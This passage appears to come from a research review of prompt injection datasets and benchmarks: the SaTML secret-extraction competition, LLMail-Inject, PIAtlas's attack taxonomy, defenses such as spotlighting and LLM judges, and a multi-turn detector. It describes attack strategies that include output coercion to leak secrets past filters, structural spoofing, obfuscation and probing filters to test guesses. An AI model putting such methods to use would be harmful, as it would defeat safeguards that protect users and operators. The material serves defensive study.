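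PICorpus leaves out much of what distinguishes the SaTML data, including the model's replies, the filters and the order of messages in a conversation. Its records contain the attack text and a few descriptive fields, such as the source dataset and whether a person or a program wrote the text. Damianakis and Psounis say that PICorpus does not replace the original datasets, and anyone studying how a filter failed or how an attacker built up to a request still needs the original chats.

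### How PIAtlas classifies the competition's strategies

PIAtlas classifies attacks by how their text is built, leaving aside what the attacker wants and how the text reaches the model. It has six classes, which divide into 34 techniques:

| Class | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Gives, overrides or embeds a command |
| Structural spoofing | Formats text to look like part of the system or conversation |
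| Obfuscation | Encodes, rewords or breaks up the instruction |
| Social engineering | Gives the model a reason to comply |
| Scenario framing | Sets up a role, a fiction or a special mode |
| Output coercion | Dictates the form of the reply |

Damianakis and Psounis had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 PICorpus records with these techniques and quote the words that justified each label. The first author then labeled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels agreed closely on the classes.

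None of the records that Damianakis and Psounis labeled came from the SaTML data. They labeled only templates, meaning attack wordings they could separate from a particular request, and they list all 47,682 SaTML strings as whole texts with no separable request. Their breakdown of the labeled records by source does not include the competition. Their statistics on how often attackers use each technique therefore do not describe the SaTML chats.

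The gap affects one of Damianakis and Psounis's main findings, that attackers who face a live defense favor methods that are less common in ordinary benchmarks. Structural spoofing appeared in 76% of the labeled templates from these attackers and 35% of those from benchmarks, while obfuscation appeared in 69% and 5%. All of the attackers' templates came from LLMail-Inject, and Damianakis and Psounis recommend repeating the analysis on other competitions. The SaTML strings are an obvious choice because they are already in the corpus and were also written against live defenses.

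Separately, Damianakis and Psounis classified the strategies that Debenedetti and colleagues describe in the competition report. Of the 18 entries in their list, ten involve output coercion, such as asking for the secret in an altered form, and none involves structural spoofing. In the LLMail-Inject sample, output coercion appeared in only 12% of templates.

The difference is probably due to the tasks. SaTML attackers had to get the secret past filters that examined the reply, so it made sense to control the reply's form. In LLMail-Inject, the attack arrived inside an email, which the assistant was supposed to treat as data, so attackers had more reason to make it look like an instruction from the user or the system. However, the 18 entries come from the winners' accounts and two example chats, not from a sample of attacks, so they do not show how common each method was among the other teams.

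Some SaTML teams used a filter's behavior to check whether a candidate string was the secret. PIAtlas does not cover this strategy because it treats it as a search method, not a way of constructing text. To study the strategy, a researcher would need the sequence of messages and replies, which PICorpus omits.

### From a secret in a chat to an email assistant

The closest successor to the SaTML competition is LLMail-Inject, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025 and attracted 839 participants. Its organizers included Ahmed Salem and Giovanni Cherubin, who had also worked on the SaTML competition. In their LLMail-Inject paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues cite the SaTML report as related work and follow the same data card format, but they do not describe any experiments on the SaTML chats.

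Participants wrote an email, which the organizers placed among others in a simulated mailbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarize recent messages or answer a question about them. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defenses did not flag it, and the assistant sent a message with the recipient and content the participant had been told to produce.

| | SaTML competition | LLMail-Inject |
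|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| Goal | Extract a six-character secret | Make the assistant send a particular email |
| Feedback to the attacker | The filtered reply | Which steps succeeded, without the reply |
| Authors of the defenses | Competing teams | The organizers |
| Attackers' knowledge of the defenses | Whatever they could infer from replies | How each defense worked, but not all its details |
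| Attempts | 137,063 chats | 461,640 submissions |
| Distinct texts | 40,878 first messages | 208,095 prompts |
| Times of attempts | Not listed in the data card | Included |

Another difference is that SaTML teams could filter only the model's replies, while the LLMail-Inject defenses dealt mainly with the incoming emails. One defense, spotlighting, marked the email text with unusual characters and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. Another was a commercial text classifier from Microsoft. A third, TaskTracker, compared the model's internal activations before and after it read the emails to detect whether the model had drifted from the user's task. The organizers also used a second language model as a judge and tested all of these defenses together.

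When Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the LLMail-Inject defenses on first-phase attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool, the LLM judge detected 99.4% of them, while two versions of the text classifier caught 60% and 68%. The judge also wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 ordinary business emails from the Enron archive. Its detection rate was much higher than the experience of the SaTML winners, who had little trust in LLM filters, might suggest. However, the judge had an easier job, because it only had to decide whether an email contained an attack. An LLM filter in the SaTML competition had at most 512 characters of instructions and often had to rewrite replies without damaging them.

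In the second phase, no submission succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses combined. That phase lasted five weeks, about as long as the SaTML attack phase, in which every defense was broken. Combining stronger defenses probably helped, but the attackers also had a harder task and could not see what the model wrote. The combined defenses flagged 10% of the Enron emails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for real use without further adjustment.

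Abdelnabi and colleagues also propose a measure that would suit the SaTML data. They argue that the share of successful submissions depends too much on where teams choose to spend their effort, so they instead calculate the share of teams attacking a defense that eventually beat it. When GPT-4o-mini was the target and the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email, this was 60% for the text classifier, 32% for the judge and 17% for all defenses combined. The nearest SaTML figure is 51%, the share of team-and-defense pairs with at least one success, but this averages over 44 very different defenses. Calculating the rate for each defense would rank them more fairly than the success rate per chat, although it would still depend on which teams chose to attack them.

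In their appendix, Abdelnabi and colleagues compare eleven benchmarks and competitions. They credit the SaTML dataset with adaptive attacks, tests of real defenses and a full public release, but not with indirect attacks or tests of a complete agent. These judgments are fair. The size column is less helpful because it counts all SaTML chats but only unique LLMail-Inject prompts. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the units differ and intend the column only as a rough guide. When both datasets are counted the same way, LLMail-Inject has more than three times as many attempts and four to five times as many distinct texts. The comparison also has no column for multi-turn conversations, where the SaTML data have the advantage.

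### Replaying old attacks on newer models

Abdelnabi and colleagues sent recorded LLMail-Inject attacks to four models that the competition had not used, without adapting the attacks to them:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

Meta had trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection, and fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded against it. The old attacks therefore revealed weaknesses that those benchmarks had not. Newer models have since been released, and the results do not show how they would perform.

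The search results include no similar replay of the SaTML chats. One would be useful, but it would be harder to score than a replay of LLMail-Inject, where a program can check the record of the email the assistant tried to send. A program that searched SaTML replies only for the intact secret would miss encoded leaks, so researchers would need a way to decode the replies, perhaps with a language model. They could test an automatic decoder on the recorded successes, where the correct string is known.

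Longer chats pose another problem, because an attacker wrote each later message in response to an earlier reply. If a new model answers the opening question differently, the next recorded message may no longer fit. The researcher could insert the old model's replies, but would then be testing how the new model continues a conversation it did not have. Single-message chats avoid this problem and make up about 82% of the dataset, so they would be a sensible place to start. The researcher would still need to change or remove messages that mention a particular decoy or suspected secret.

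### Relevant work that leaves the dataset out

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister and colleagues studied almost the same task, password extraction. They cite the HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust papers but not the SaTML report. They criticize public benchmarks because many attacks in them are not adaptive and model providers can easily block them. The SaTML chats would have been a useful exception, since attackers wrote them against live defenses and could change their approach after each reply.

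In the Gandalf study, Pfister and colleagues combined their attacks with separate data from ordinary users to estimate how often a defense interferes with legitimate requests. They found that instructions in the system prompt can make answers less useful even when the model does not refuse. The published SaTML chats come only from attackers, so they cannot be used on their own to measure how defenses affect legitimate requests.

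Some recent collections for testing detectors also draw on other sources. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) takes 8,423 of its attacks from the SPML dataset and adds smaller numbers from two other public datasets, along with attacks generated from templates. *PromptShield* (2025) includes HackAPrompt among its sources but not the SaTML data, plausibly because chats in which the user is the attacker do not fit easily into its design. It treats ordinary conversation as harmless and adds attacks only to structured application inputs, in which an instruction comes with separate data.

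The clearest omission is in *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), a paper on detecting attacks that develop over several messages, which states that no public multi-turn prompt injection dataset exists. The SaTML dataset had been public since June 2024 and contains about 24,800 chats with more than one attacker message, roughly 1,760 of them successful. Corll counts HackAPrompt as a prompt injection dataset even though its attacks are also direct, so directness cannot explain why the SaTML dataset was left out.

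Corll wanted to detect such attacks in a proxy, a program between an application and a language model that has to decide quickly whether to block a request. The detector searches each user message for suspicious phrases in several categories and gives the message a score between 0 and 1. Averaging these scores works badly: four messages that each score 0.5 have an average of 0.5, the same as one such message alone. Corll therefore starts with the highest score and adds to it:

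conversation score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

The bonuses apply when scores keep rising or the user repeats nearly the same message. The total cannot exceed 1, and the proxy blocks the request at 0.7 or above. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category now receive at least 0.95, so the proxy blocks them.

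To test the formula, Corll combined 5,529 suspicious sentences from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, into 579 artificial conversations and added nine handwritten attacks. The detector caught 90.8% of these 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. These results show that the formula can combine warning signs, but they are weaker evidence of how well it detects real attacks. Corll had selected the sentences using the detector's own categories, so the artificial attacks were likely to contain the kinds of phrases it searches for.

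The SaTML chats would have made a harder test. Winning attackers sometimes began with harmless questions and asked for the secret only later, perhaps in an altered form and without any typical attack phrase. Corll's detector missed every attack in two other datasets that used innocent-sounding language, and it might miss many SaTML attacks for the same reason. Corll excluded those two datasets from the main results because they tested for harmful content and social engineering, which the detector was not designed to catch.

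The two projects also define an attack differently. Corll labeled 60 conversations as harmless even though each contained one suspicious message among several ordinary ones, because the detector was meant to tolerate isolated phrases. In the SaTML competition, one such message could be enough to reveal the secret. A researcher would have to resolve this difference and separate real attempts from harmless probing before using the chats.

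For some purposes, fewer than 24,800 chats are suitable. Corll's bonus for rising scores requires at least three attacker messages, and about half of the multi-message chats have only two, which leaves around 12,000 SaTML chats that are long enough. Many attackers also repeated their attempts in new chats instead of continuing the old one, and a detector that scores each conversation separately would miss this repetition. The SaTML data include an identifier for each attacker, so researchers could test a detector that follows the same person across conversations.

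Corll released the code for building the test conversations but not the full data, because the sources had different redistribution terms. The SaTML dataset's MIT license would have allowed Corll to publish a test set made from its chats.
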